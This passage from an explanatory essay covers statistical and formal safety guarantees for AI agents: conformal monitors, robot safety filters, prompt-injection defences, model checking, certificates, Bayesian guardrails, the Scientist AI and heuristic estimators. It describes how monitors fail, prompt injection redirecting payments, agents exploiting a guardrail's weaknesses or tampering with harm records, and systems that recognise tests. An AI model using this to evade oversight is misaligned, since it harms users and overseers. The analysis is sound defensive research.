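The number of calibration cases also limits how small α can be. If k is larger than n, there is no k-th smallest score, so the method sets the threshold to infinity and the shortlist becomes the whole catalogue. This happens unless n is at least 1/α − 1. The refill agent's limit is an error rate of one in 10,000, which requires at least 9,999 cases.

A conformal guarantee can limit the error rate to p = 0.0001 with 9,999 calibration cases, fewer than the 30,000 failure-free tests that the 3/n bound requires, but the limit applies only to the average error rate over all possible calibration sets. With 9,999 cases, the threshold is the highest score. The resulting error rate exceeds p only if all n scores fall below the level that a fraction p of scores exceed. This has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so about 37% of calibration sets would give a threshold that breaks the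 limit. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 cases, because the equation is the same one that gives the 3/n bound. A conformal guarantee doesn't require the developer to trust the model, but it needs just as much data to support the same claim with the same confidence.

### Bounding the expected harm

Coverage treats every error alike, whereas safety arguments usually concern a particular harm. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to any loss, meaning a number that measures how bad an outcome is, provided that it has a maximum B and never rises as the system becomes more cautious. Let R(λ) be the average loss on the n calibration cases at a level of caution λ. The developer picks the least cautious level at which

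(n/(n + 1)) R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The second term accounts for the worst possible loss on the next case. If the cases are exchangeable, the expected loss on the next case is then at most α. Ordinary split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 when the prediction set misses the right answer and 0 otherwise.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a conformal guarantee on a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut. They calibrated the model on 1,000 images so that it would miss at most 10% of a polyp's pixels on average, then checked it on 781 others. Over 1,000 random divisions of the images, the model missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

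The same calculation suits a monitor that must catch the refill agent's harmful orders. A second model gives each proposed order a risk score. Orders that score at or below a threshold τ go to the pharmacy, and the rest go to a physician. The loss is 1 if the monitor releases a harmful order and 0 otherwise. Pharmacists label n past orders as harmful or harmless, and the developers choose the highest threshold at which

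(harmful orders released + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If the limit is one in 10,000 and the calibration set has 9,999 labelled orders, the monitor must not release any of the harmful ones. With 49,999 labelled orders, it may release up to four. If the monitor is bad at telling harmful orders from safe ones, the threshold will be so low that nearly every order goes to a physician, and the agent will be of little use even though the limit still holds.

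*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to AI agents that operate a phone. One model scores the risk of each tap or swipe before it happens. The phone carries out the low-risk actions, and a second model decides whether to cancel the others, ask the user or have the agent reconsider. Feng and colleagues say that setting α to 0.01 ensures that on average no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. However, their formula divides by all the actions the agent proposes, not just those the phone carries out. If the phone carries out only half of the proposed actions, up to 2% of its autonomous actions could be harmful.

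A monitor has at least three error rates. Suppose the refill agent proposes 100 harmful orders in 100,000 requests, and the monitor releases half of all orders, including ten of the harmful ones.

| Rate | In the example | What a conformal guarantee needs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful orders released, per request | 1 in 10,000 | Labelled orders that represent all requests |
| Share of harmful orders that the monitor misses | 10% | Harmful orders that represent those in real use |
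| Harmful orders, per order released | 1 in 5,000 | Labelled orders, and a method for losses that can rise with caution |

A stricter threshold can make the last rate worse. If the stricter monitor holds back many safe orders and few harmful ones, harmful orders become a larger share of what remains. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that for losses of this kind their rule can miss its target by almost any amount. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, offer a version that works for such losses if the loss changes smoothly with the threshold. The bound rises by an amount that depends on how far replacing one calibration case could move the threshold. They tested the method on answers that an old model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, gave to medical questions. It removed doubtful claims from each answer and kept the share of false claims among the rest at or below every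 target they tried.

The calibration set for the miss rate contains only harmful orders, and nine are enough to guarantee a rate of at most 10%. If one proposed order in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor misses at most a tenth of those, it releases at most one harmful order per 10,000 requests. But at that rate it takes about 9,000 requests to find nine harmful orders, so this method only slightly reduces the number of requests needed. Testers could plant harmful orders instead, but the monitor, like an AI judge, may miss a larger share of real ones.

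### Safety filters and robots

Engineers have used conformal prediction for similar monitors in robotics. A safety filter lets an ordinary controller drive until the filter predicts danger, then hands over to a more cautious controller. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) studied a simulated car that overtakes another while a third approaches. They trained five filters that differed only in their random starting points. Each predicts how much room the car will have at its tightest moment if the cautious controller takes over. The researchers measured how far each filter overestimated that room in 10,000 calibration states, and subtracted a margin large enough to cover 94% of the errors. The filter intervenes when the corrected prediction falls to zero.

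In 50 trials, the car crashed or left the road 46% of the time without a filter, 2% to 22% of the time with one of five single filters, and 4% of the time with an ensemble that followed the most optimistic of the five at each step. The ensemble did nearly as well as the best single filter without anyone having to know which one was best. But with only 50 trials, the difference between 2% and 4% is a single trial.

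The 94% guarantee covers one prediction at one moment and does not directly cover the safety of the car's whole run. It also assumes that the car encounters states like those in the calibration set. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false, because they collected the calibration states with a filter that had no margin. Adding the margin makes the filter intervene earlier, in states that the cautious controller rarely encountered in training. The filter with the largest margin had the most violations, and raising the required coverage did not steadily reduce them.

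They therefore added a second stage, which runs the finished system from fresh starting points and counts the failures. They derive its guarantee from conformal prediction by setting α after counting the failures, although the conformal theorem requires α to be fixed beforehand. Their formula is nevertheless the same as the ordinary binomial confidence bound. Under that bound, two failures in 50 runs give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 12%.

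*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone alarm built from a small number of human-labelled examples. A person watches simulated flights and stops any that look unsafe. The system stores the state in which each unsafe flight ended, and later raises an alarm when the drone comes close to one of those states. Conformal prediction sets the alarm distance so that at most a chosen fraction ε of flights that become unsafe do so without an alarm. With N unsafe examples, ε can be as low as 1/(N + 1), or about 4% for the 25 examples in the paper's main simulation.

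An alarm doesn't prevent collisions by itself, so Feldman and colleagues also had the drone steer back towards a past safe flight whenever it predicted an alarm. With ε at 10%, this cut the collision rate from 52% to 14% in 50 simulated flights. If missed alarms caused all the remaining collisions, the rate would be about 5%. They call that figure heuristic because the alarm's guarantee covers the original controller, not the manoeuvre that follows an alarm. When they only told the drone to avoid the suspect region, 32% of flights still ended in collisions, many near the corners of obstacles, where the old examples gave no warning. In another test, one of them labelled 52 of 100 simulated flights as unsafe, and they then flew a real drone 30 times. The drone avoided some of its earlier unsafe behaviour, such as flying through a ladder, but 30 flights are too few to establish a low failure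 rate.

In both studies, acting on the guarantee changed the situations it covered. Prinster and colleagues address one form of this problem, in which a developer replaces a safe version of an agent with a new one. The developer can't know how the world will respond to the new version, but can calculate how much more likely each action has become. Their method estimates the new version's risk from old cases, giving more weight to those in which the agent did something that the new version does more often. It then uses conformal calibration to limit how much more likely any action may become.

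For the refill agent, this would let the old version's record count towards the new one, as long as the two behave similarly, the old version really was safe, and patients keep sending the same mix of requests. The guarantee also includes a term for unstable calibration. The exact weights take too much computation, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them. They describe the guarantee as suited to deciding whether to deploy a system across a population, and less informative about whether a particular action is safe.

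### Rare fields in an agent's actions

Much of the work applying conformal prediction to language models uses it to delete doubtful claims from answers. This limits how many answers contain a falsehood, but according to *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026), it often leaves answers incomplete or unhelpful. For agents, the strongest application in 2026 is probably in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), which deals with prompt injection. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. An agent paying an invoice, for example, might read the right amount but send the money to an attacker's account.

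Such an agent acts by filling in the fields of a command, such as the account, the amount and a message. Text from an email can properly influence the message but should never determine the account. Rahman and colleagues show that the average violation rate across fields can stay within its guaranteed limit while the important fields fail more often. If a fraction p of fields have a certain role and the average violation rate is at most α, the rate for that role can be as high as α/p. In one of their benchmarks, about 12% of fields were targets, meaning fields that determine where an action goes. An average limit of 1% therefore allows violations in up to about 8% of targets. In another benchmark, a method with a limit of 10% had an overall violation rate of only 2.9%, yet it let through every target field that the attacker had changed.

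Rahman and colleagues calibrate a separate threshold for each role, as a developer might for each group of patients. With a limit of 1% for target fields, the violation rate was between 0% and 0.3% across six language models, while every method with a single threshold exceeded the limit on at least one model. But separate thresholds left the agents with a low utility score, between 9% and 15%, which reflects how much legitimate work they could still do. These figures also come from a detector that could see the attacker's intended text, which no real detector could. The researchers present this detector as an upper bound on what detection can achieve, and use a weaker one without that access in other tests.

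Small groups have too little data here too. The calibration sets contained at most 22 credential fields, such as passwords, and for some models hardly any. The lowest limit the method could guarantee for credentials averaged 7% for the model with the most credential fields and 64% for the model with the fewest, so Rahman and colleagues pooled credentials with other high-risk roles. The pooled guarantee is still an average, and could hide failures in credentials just as the original one hid failures in targets. Fields from the same episode may also fail together, so the number of fields can overstate the amount of evidence, as the number of reworded test requests did.

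The violation rate depends on how common attacks are, because its denominator includes fields that nobody attacked. In these benchmarks, attackers attacked roughly nine in ten target fields. In ordinary use, attacks would be much rarer, and a system could meet a 1% limit while letting most of them through. Rahman and colleagues therefore also offer a guarantee for attacked fields alone, which requires a calibration set of attacked fields.

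Either guarantee holds only if the new fields are exchangeable with the calibration fields. Even a change in the model's settings can break this condition. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) found that altering the randomness or numerical precision of eight small language models after calibration made their coverage less reliable than it had seemed. Attackers can also break the condition by changing their methods. Rahman and colleagues kept their thresholds fixed under eight kinds of change, including new attacks and different models, and the violation rates stayed within the limits every time. They report this as an experimental result, and claim a guarantee for new conditions only after recalibrating on data from those conditions.

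## What does probabilistic verification prove about learned systems?

Probabilistic verification calculates how likely harm is within a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Unlike failure-free testing and conformal calibration, which need cases from the conditions the system will meet, it can cover situations that nobody has tested. Some of its results are proofs, but they prove only that the system is safe if the world model is right. For a learned system that deals with people, the model is usually the most doubtful part.

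### Exact probabilities inside a model

In probabilistic model checking, an engineer lists the states a system can be in and the probability of moving from each state to every other. A program then calculates the exact probability of ever reaching a bad state.

Suppose that after each answer from a patient, the refill agent asks another question with probability 0.2, places a safe order with probability 0.7, passes the request to a physician with probability 0.0999, and places a harmful order with probability 0.0001. Let x be the probability that the request ends in a harmful order. That can happen at once, or after another question, which puts the agent back where it was:

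x = 0.0001 + 0.2x, so x = 0.000125.

The agent exceeds its limit of one in 10,000, even though the chance of a harmful order after any one answer is exactly at the limit. A real model has one such equation for every state, and the checker solves them together. If the engineer can't estimate a probability, such as the chance that a patient will mention a second medicine, the model can leave it unspecified, and the checker reports the worst case.

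The answer is only as good as the probabilities that go in, and over a long task a small error in them becomes a large one. Take an agent that performs 1,000 steps, with a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful failure at each. The probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%.

If the true chance per step is three in 100,000, the risk is about 3%. The checker would still report 1%, and a reviewer who allows 2% would approve the agent. By the 3/n bound, 100,000 failure-free steps rule out only rates above three in 100,000, so a developer with that much data can't tell an agent with a 1% risk from one with a 3% risk. A cautious engineer would give each probability a range that fits the data and have the checker use the worst values in it.

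Better numbers don't help if the model has the wrong structure. The equation above assumes that a harmful order is as likely after the fifth question as after the first, but a patient who needs five questions probably has a complicated history. Adding the history to the model makes it much larger. Forty yes-or-no facts about a patient give about a trillion states, and nobody can list the internal states of a language model. Engineers usually replace the learned part with a few probabilities estimated from its behaviour, so the proof depends on those estimates.

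### Simulated runs

When a model is too large to solve, statistical model checking runs it many times and counts the failures. Let p be the model's true failure probability and p̂ the fraction of n independent runs that fail. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05. Solving for n with a precision of ε = 0.01 gives

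n ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400.

The method needs the same number of runs for a model with ten states as for one with ten trillion, so it works even when the model contains a large neural network. Greater precision, however, requires many more runs. The refill agent's limit is 0.0001, and estimating a rate to within that margin by this formula would take 184 million runs. If none of the runs fail, the 3/n bound applies and 30,000 are enough.

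Probabilistic verification gives a statistical bound on what happens in the simulator. Simulated requests are easy to generate, so a developer can run enough of them to make the statistical error as small as they like. Almost all the remaining error then comes from the simulator itself. For example, if simulated patients forget to mention a second medicine one time in 100 and real patients forget one time in 30, extra runs make the estimate more precise but don't correct the error caused by this difference.

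### Learned certificates

Some proofs show that a system stays safe without listing or simulating its states. Suppose a patient takes up to 50 milligrams of a drug each day and the body keeps half of what it held the day before. If x is today's level and d is the next dose, tomorrow's level is 0.5x + d. Levels above 120 are dangerous, and every patient starts at 100 or below. The function B(x) = x − 100 is zero or less at every starting level and positive at every dangerous one. From any level up to 100, the next is at most 0.5 × 100 + 50 = 100, so B never becomes positive, and no permitted sequence of doses can raise a patient to a dangerous level.

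B is a barrier function, one kind of certificate. It covers infinitely many sequences of doses with one line of arithmetic, but that arithmetic assumes the body keeps half the drug. If a patient with kidney disease kept 70%, the level could go from 100 to 120 and then to 134. The patient would be in danger by the second day even though the proof contained no error.

When the system behaves randomly, the certificate is a function that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its expected value never rises from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the function's value at the start. If that value is 0.001, the risk is at most one in 1,000, however long the system runs.

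Nobody can write such a function by hand for a robot with dozens of interacting parts, so researchers train a neural network to serve as one. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann explains that a certificate is much easier to check than to find. AI can therefore search for one, while a small, trusted program checks the result.

A formal check proves that the conditions hold in every state of the model. One way to do this is to divide the states into small boxes and prove the conditions for each box. This works however the network was trained, but dividing each of ten variables into ten intervals already gives ten billion boxes.

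The check that needs less computation is to test the conditions on random states. If 30,000 states pass, the developer can be 95% confident that at most one state in 10,000 breaks them. But the barrier argument needs the conditions to hold at every step, and one bad state may be enough to let the system escape. Even if each of 1,000 steps landed on a fresh random state, the bound would allow an almost 10% chance of reaching a bad one. The chance could be higher if the controller spends most of its time near the edge of the safe region, where the network is most likely to be wrong. A certificate that has passed only a sampled check is therefore an estimate of safety. The developer can still get a valid bound on the probability of failure by simulating whole runs and counting failures, but that bound doesn't depend on the certificate.

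### Where are the missing states?

Other methods estimate the reachable set, meaning all the states that a system could be in after a given time. They simulate the system from many random starting points and draw a region around the endpoints. The usual guarantees, including those from conformal calibration, limit the probability that a new run ends outside the region, but not how far outside it ends. A region might contain 99.99% of a drone's endpoints and miss a cluster above a motorway.

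Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, worked out in July when covering most of the probability also locates the reachable states. They need three conditions. The set of starting states must have no thin spikes, the system must not pull neighbouring states apart faster than a known rate L, and no part of the starting set may have much less than its fair share of the samples. Every ball of radius r around a reachable state then contains a probability of at least

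Γ = ρ (r / (2e^(LT)R))ⁿ.

Here n is the number of state variables, T is the time, R is the size of the starting set, and ρ is the lowest sampling density as a fraction of the uniform density. A region that misses less than Γ of the probability can't miss a whole ball, so every reachable state lies within r of the region.

But Γ shrinks very fast as variables are added. With uniform sampling, LT = 1 and an accuracy of a tenth of R, the region may miss about one endpoint in 3,000 for two variables, but only one in 26 billion for six. By the formula of Liu and colleagues, 163,000 runs are enough for 95% confidence with two variables, and 58 trillion with six. The second figure may be far more than necessary, but they also proved that any method based on independent samples needs at least about seven million runs to succeed on every such system.

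Choosing the starting points carefully instead of at random helps somewhat. Results from simulations of a robot arm imply that halving the error took about 12 times as many random samples with four variables and 65 times as many with eight. When an algorithm searched for informative starting points, it took about 7 times as many samples with four variables and 23 times as many with eight.

A developer who wants only a failure rate can often ignore a rare region, since the system seldom goes there. The region's location matters when the operational distribution may change or when an attacker can choose the starting point. The theorem also covers only systems with a fixed controller, and it requires a value for L, which comes from the world model when the theorem is applied to a system's real surroundings.

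### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building whole AI systems around this kind of argument. Their framework has a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows how far the system meets the specification within the world model. They argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, partly because the system might recognise a test and behave differently. They point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation.

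They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Level 0 means the component is missing or gives no guarantee, and the table shows some of the higher levels.

| Component | Low level | Middle level | High level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 4: models formally verified against the laws of physics |
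| Safety specification (0–7) | 2: natural language that a black-box AI interprets | 4: formal logic, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts | 7: a complete encoding of everything humans might want |
| Verifier (0–10) | 2: a standard set of tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a sound upper bound on the probability of failure |

Level 5, the top level for world models, uses no model because the specification must hold in every possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at Level 8 or above. A Level 8 verifier can run for a limited time and report how much it has not yet covered, and Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read.

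A "guarantee" here can be a proof, a bound, or an estimate of a bound that would converge with more computing power. A high level for one component doesn't make up for a low level in another. For example, a Level 9 verifier with a Level 1 world model would give a rigorous limit on how many simulated patients the refill agent harms, but that limit might not hold for real patients.

Specifications become harder to write as the harm they rule out becomes more general. A maximum dose takes one line of code, but a rule against injuring the patient would need a model of the patient's body. One of the paper's examples, a medical diagnosis agent, has a model of the human body as its world model. Easier goals include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and computers that provably refuse a login without the right credentials.

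### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough for such guarantees. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this bound is 99% if ε is one in 100,000, but only 37% if ε is one in 1,000. The same proof can therefore give a strong or weak guarantee depending on ε, which somebody has to estimate.

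Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because such an AI has to predict the results only of the plan it chooses, whereas a verifier has to limit the harm from every plan the AI might choose. The AI's model might also be unreadable. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest listing a range of things people might do and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. For the refill agent, that range would have to include patients who never mention a second medicine, and few orders are safe for every such patient.

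Their last reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and in a world model they are at least written down. This seems right, and it is probably the best reason to build one. A reviewer who reads that the body keeps half the drug overnight can ask whether that holds for patients with kidney disease. With a test score, the same assumption would be hidden in the choice of patients. But a reviewer can question only what is in the model, and the chance that it leaves out something important is part of the wider doubt about the whole argument.

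### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple first directed. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its backers hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifiable "gatekeeper".

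The programme now has a different aim. In late 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the capabilities he wanted would soon exist anyway. ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical systems and moved the programme's main focus to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says that progress had disproved the idea that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, the new director, writes in the new plan that international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely.

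The programme is due to end in late 2027. It now mainly funds open-source tools that help AI agents write formal models and proofs. On a more recent version of its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, working in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks each finished system.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, but the changes also move the programme to a field where world models are much easier to build. For a piece of security software, the model is largely a list of permitted inputs and of things an attacker can do. Proofs about such software have a good record. Ammann cites seL4, the verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks in tests that included a crewed helicopter. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some verified systems through physical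 weaknesses in the hardware that the proofs did not cover.

### A Bayesian guardrail

A verifier can keep many world models and weigh them by the evidence, instead of relying on one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that checks each action before an AI agent takes it and rejects the action if any sufficiently plausible world model assigns it a high probability of harm.

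Suppose the refill agent proposes an unusual combination of drugs, and the guardrail has three theories about it.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm if true |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 90% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mild interaction | 9.9% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Severe interaction | 0.1% | 1 in 5 |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the posterior, is about three in 10,000. But if the severe theory counts as plausible, the guardrail uses that theory's figure of 20% and blocks the order.

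The result depends on which theories are considered. Let P(i*) be the prior probability of the true theory i*. Evidence can temporarily lower the true theory's posterior probability, P(i* | data), but seldom by much. When the data come from i*, the expected value of 1/P(i* | data) never rises, like the certificate for random systems described earlier. The chance that 1/P(i* | data) ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δP(i*).

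The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. The total is never more than 1, so if α is less than δP(i*), the true theory stays on the list at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. This gives the bound

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) among the theories kept.

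Bengio and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds for every action at once, even if the agent's behaviour changes the data it collects. They also prove that, with independent data from a fixed source, the guardrail eventually needs only the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and chance of harm. But this second result doesn't specify how much data is enough.

The bound requires the true theory to be on the list from the start, with some prior weight. If it is missing, no value of α works. If its prior weight, P(i*), is 1% and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.0005, and the guardrail keeps all three drug theories. If P(i*) is one in a million, α must be below 0.00000005, and the guardrail will keep some far-fetched theory that predicts harm from almost any order. Nobody knows P(i*) without knowing which theory is true, so the user can't check that α is small enough.

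Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated agent that chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps. Actions earned rewards, but a reward above a certain size caused an explosion and ended the run. The agent started with up to 1,024 equally likely theories of how the rewards worked. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected nearly everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. At middle values of α, it did about as well as a simple guardrail that used the average over all theories. When α was large, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. It still overestimated the risk of most actions, because most were less dangerous, so its overall record would have made it look cautious.

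Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted any action with a risk of up to 10%. Twenty-five actions at that limit would cause an explosion 93% of the time. A guardrail that checks actions one at a time therefore needs a limit set for the whole task.

The data may also come from a record of harm that can become inaccurate. While the record is accurate, the theory that predicts harm and the theory that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well, so more data can't separate them. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories and can block the first attempt to tamper with the record, if tampering is harmful under the true theory. A system that kept only the best theory might have kept the wrong one.

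### What an approximate posterior loses

All of these proofs use the exact posterior, which nobody can compute for a realistic set of theories. Bengio and colleagues expect to train a neural network to approximate it, and they list the effect of the network's errors as an open problem.

A small error in the network's probabilities can greatly change the guardrail's bound on the chance of harm. Suppose α is 0.0004 and the network gives the severe drug interaction a probability of 0.01% instead of 0.1%. The guardrail drops that theory, and its bound falls from 20% to 0.1%. An error of less than a tenth of a percentage point has made the bound 200 times lower, yet the network could still score very well on any ordinary accuracy test. The average chance of harm over the theories would have fallen only from about three in 10,000 to just over one in 10,000. Using the worst plausible theory protects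 against the unlikely danger if the posterior is exact, but it also makes the bound depend on the small probabilities that a network is least likely to get right.

The network's errors may not stay random, either. Bengio and colleagues raise the possibility that the agent could learn to exploit the network's weaknesses and get harmful actions past it. The network is also hard to check. One candidate for it is a GFlowNet, which is trained to sample theories in proportion to their plausibility. AISI lists efficiently measuring a GFlowNet's fit as an open problem, because it is hard to draw samples from the correct distribution for comparison.

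### The Scientist AI

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. Its main project, the Scientist AI, is meant to supply the missing predictor. In July 2026 the group published a safety case for it, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues).

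The Predictor would estimate the probability that a statement is true, given everything in its training data. The data would separate "someone claimed X" from "X", so that the Predictor learns to explain what people say without adopting their goals. Training would never reward the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. A guardrail would use the Predictor to estimate how much more likely harm is if the system gives an answer than if it gives none, and would withhold the answer if the increase is too large. This guardrail would use the Predictor's overall probability of harm, whereas the 2024 version searched for the plausible theory under which harm was most likely.

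The safety case addresses the possibility that the predictor itself has goals and skews its answers to serve them, which the earlier bounds left aside. Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor, under assumptions about how training works and how rare dangerous predictors are. They argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, that few of the networks training could start from would do this, and that nothing in training would push towards it.

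How much this shows depends on how rare coordinated errors are. If a catastrophe required 100 answers to be wrong in a particular direction, and each independently had an even chance of going that way, the probability would be about one in 10³⁰. But a network's answers share the same weights, so one mistaken idea could shift all 100 together. The theorem allows for this by including a term for how common dangerous predictors are among those with a similar training score. The paper gives reasons to expect that term to be small, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the case as resting on assumptions that the team proposes to test by experiment.

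The guarantee is also relative to the exact posterior, not the real world. If the training data contain no sign that two drugs interact, a perfectly honest Predictor will approve the combination. The safety case does not cover such honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or the safety of larger agents built on the Predictor. For the refill agent, honest mistakes are probably the main danger.

Parts of the design are still requirements rather than working methods. For example, the safety case doesn't supply an algorithm for separating claims from facts in the training data. In late July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA for training and evaluating the core components at scale. In November, Be Giant described the system as one researchers were still building.

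## What should a reasoner expect when proof is out of reach?

The guarantees for a Bayesian guardrail assume a reasoner who can carry out any calculation. Real reasoners run out of time, so they can be uncertain even about facts that follow from what they already know. Suppose a developer writes down next year's 100,000 refill requests and fixes every random number that the agent's software will use. These inputs determine how many orders will combine two particular drugs, although nobody has computed the number. If running the software on every request would take too long and nobody has a proof, the developer needs a best guess. Researchers have tried to define what makes a guess about such a fact good, mostly by studying examples from pure mathematics.

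### Counting primes without finding them

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Y, the number of primes between e^N and e^N + 1000N, where N is one billion. By the prime number theorem, about one in N of the whole numbers near e^N is prime, so an interval of 1000N numbers should contain about 1,000 primes. If primes turn up there like independent random events, Y will typically be within about 32 of that. Christiano and his colleagues are quite confident that Y is between 500 and 2,000, unless the primes follow some undiscovered pattern.

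Proving that the count falls within even that wide range is much harder, and may require searching a trillion numbers with about 434 million digits each. The Riemann hypothesis doesn't help, because it constrains the count of primes only over far longer intervals.

Mathematicians call this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument. Most heuristic arguments use a default that Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, set out as a general rule. If a reasoner has estimates for the probabilities of A and B but knows nothing about how the two are related, the default is

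P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B).

The reasoner revises this if someone later points out a connection.

Safety arguments often rely on the same presumption. Suppose the refill agent proposes a harmful order in one request in 1,000, and a checking program misses one in ten of the errors that testers plant in ordinary requests. If the two failures are independent, one harmful order gets through per 10,000 requests, which is exactly the limit. Then someone points out that half of the agent's real errors concern patients with kidney disease, and that the checker misses half of those. If it still misses one in ten of the others, the estimate rises to 0.001 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.0003, three times the limit.

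### The heuristic estimator

Christiano, Neyman and Xu asked whether an algorithm could do this kind of reasoning. A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm, G, that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments π about it and returns a best guess, G(Y | π).

For example, let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, each of the 20 digits could be anything from 0 to 9, so the best guess for each is the average, 4.5:

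G(Y | no arguments) = 20 × 4.5 = 90.

An argument might be a proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5. The estimator should then replace one 4.5 with 5 and leave the rest alone:

G(Y | π₁₀₁) = 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5.

| Digits proved so far | Estimate of the sum |
|---|---|
| None | 90 |
| First (5) | 90.5 |
| First two (5, 4) | 90 |
| First seven | 77.5 |
| First 16 | 90 |
| All 20 | 78 |

The true sum is 78. The estimate is close to that after seven digits but returns to 90 after 16, so more evidence can make a sound estimate worse for a while.

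A heuristic estimator resembles a proof checker, a program that decides whether a mathematical proof is valid. Neither program looks for arguments of its own, so an estimate is only as good as the arguments the estimator receives. But a proof checker establishes nothing until it receives a valid proof, while a heuristic estimator always returns a number. The estimator also needs a way to combine arguments, because new ones can always change its estimate, whereas one valid proof settles a question permanently.

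Two requirements keep the estimates consistent. Linearity means that estimates add up as the quantities do:

G(aX + bY | π) = a G(X | π) + b G(Y | π).

Respect for proofs means that anyone who can prove that Y is at least zero can turn the proof into an argument that keeps the estimate of Y at zero or above.

Simple estimators easily break these rules. For example, an estimator could return the midpoint between the proven lower and upper bounds on a quantity. Suppose A and B are yes-or-no facts, and nobody can prove anything about either. Exactly one of the four combinations of answers is true, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. The estimator gives each combination a probability of 50%, the midpoint between 0% and 100%, so the total is 200%, which violates linearity.

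Presuming independence can break the other rule. Let U, V and W be quantities with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone has worked out that U and V have a covariance of 0.9, as do V and W, but nobody has computed the covariance of U and W. If the estimator assumes that it is zero, then

E[(U − 2V + W)²] = 1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2,

although a square can't be negative. A better default here is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives 0.42. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues did not know how to make such repairs efficiently in more complicated cases. They listed four further properties, such as ignoring irrelevant arguments, and knew of no estimator that had all six.

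### Estimates that a further argument overturns

The only neighbouring whole numbers that are both prime are 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbours is even and 2 is the only even prime. An estimator that presumes independence gets this wrong. A random number up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, so if x and x + 1 are treated as independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N. This grows without limit, so the estimator gives a probability of 1 to there being infinitely many pairs.

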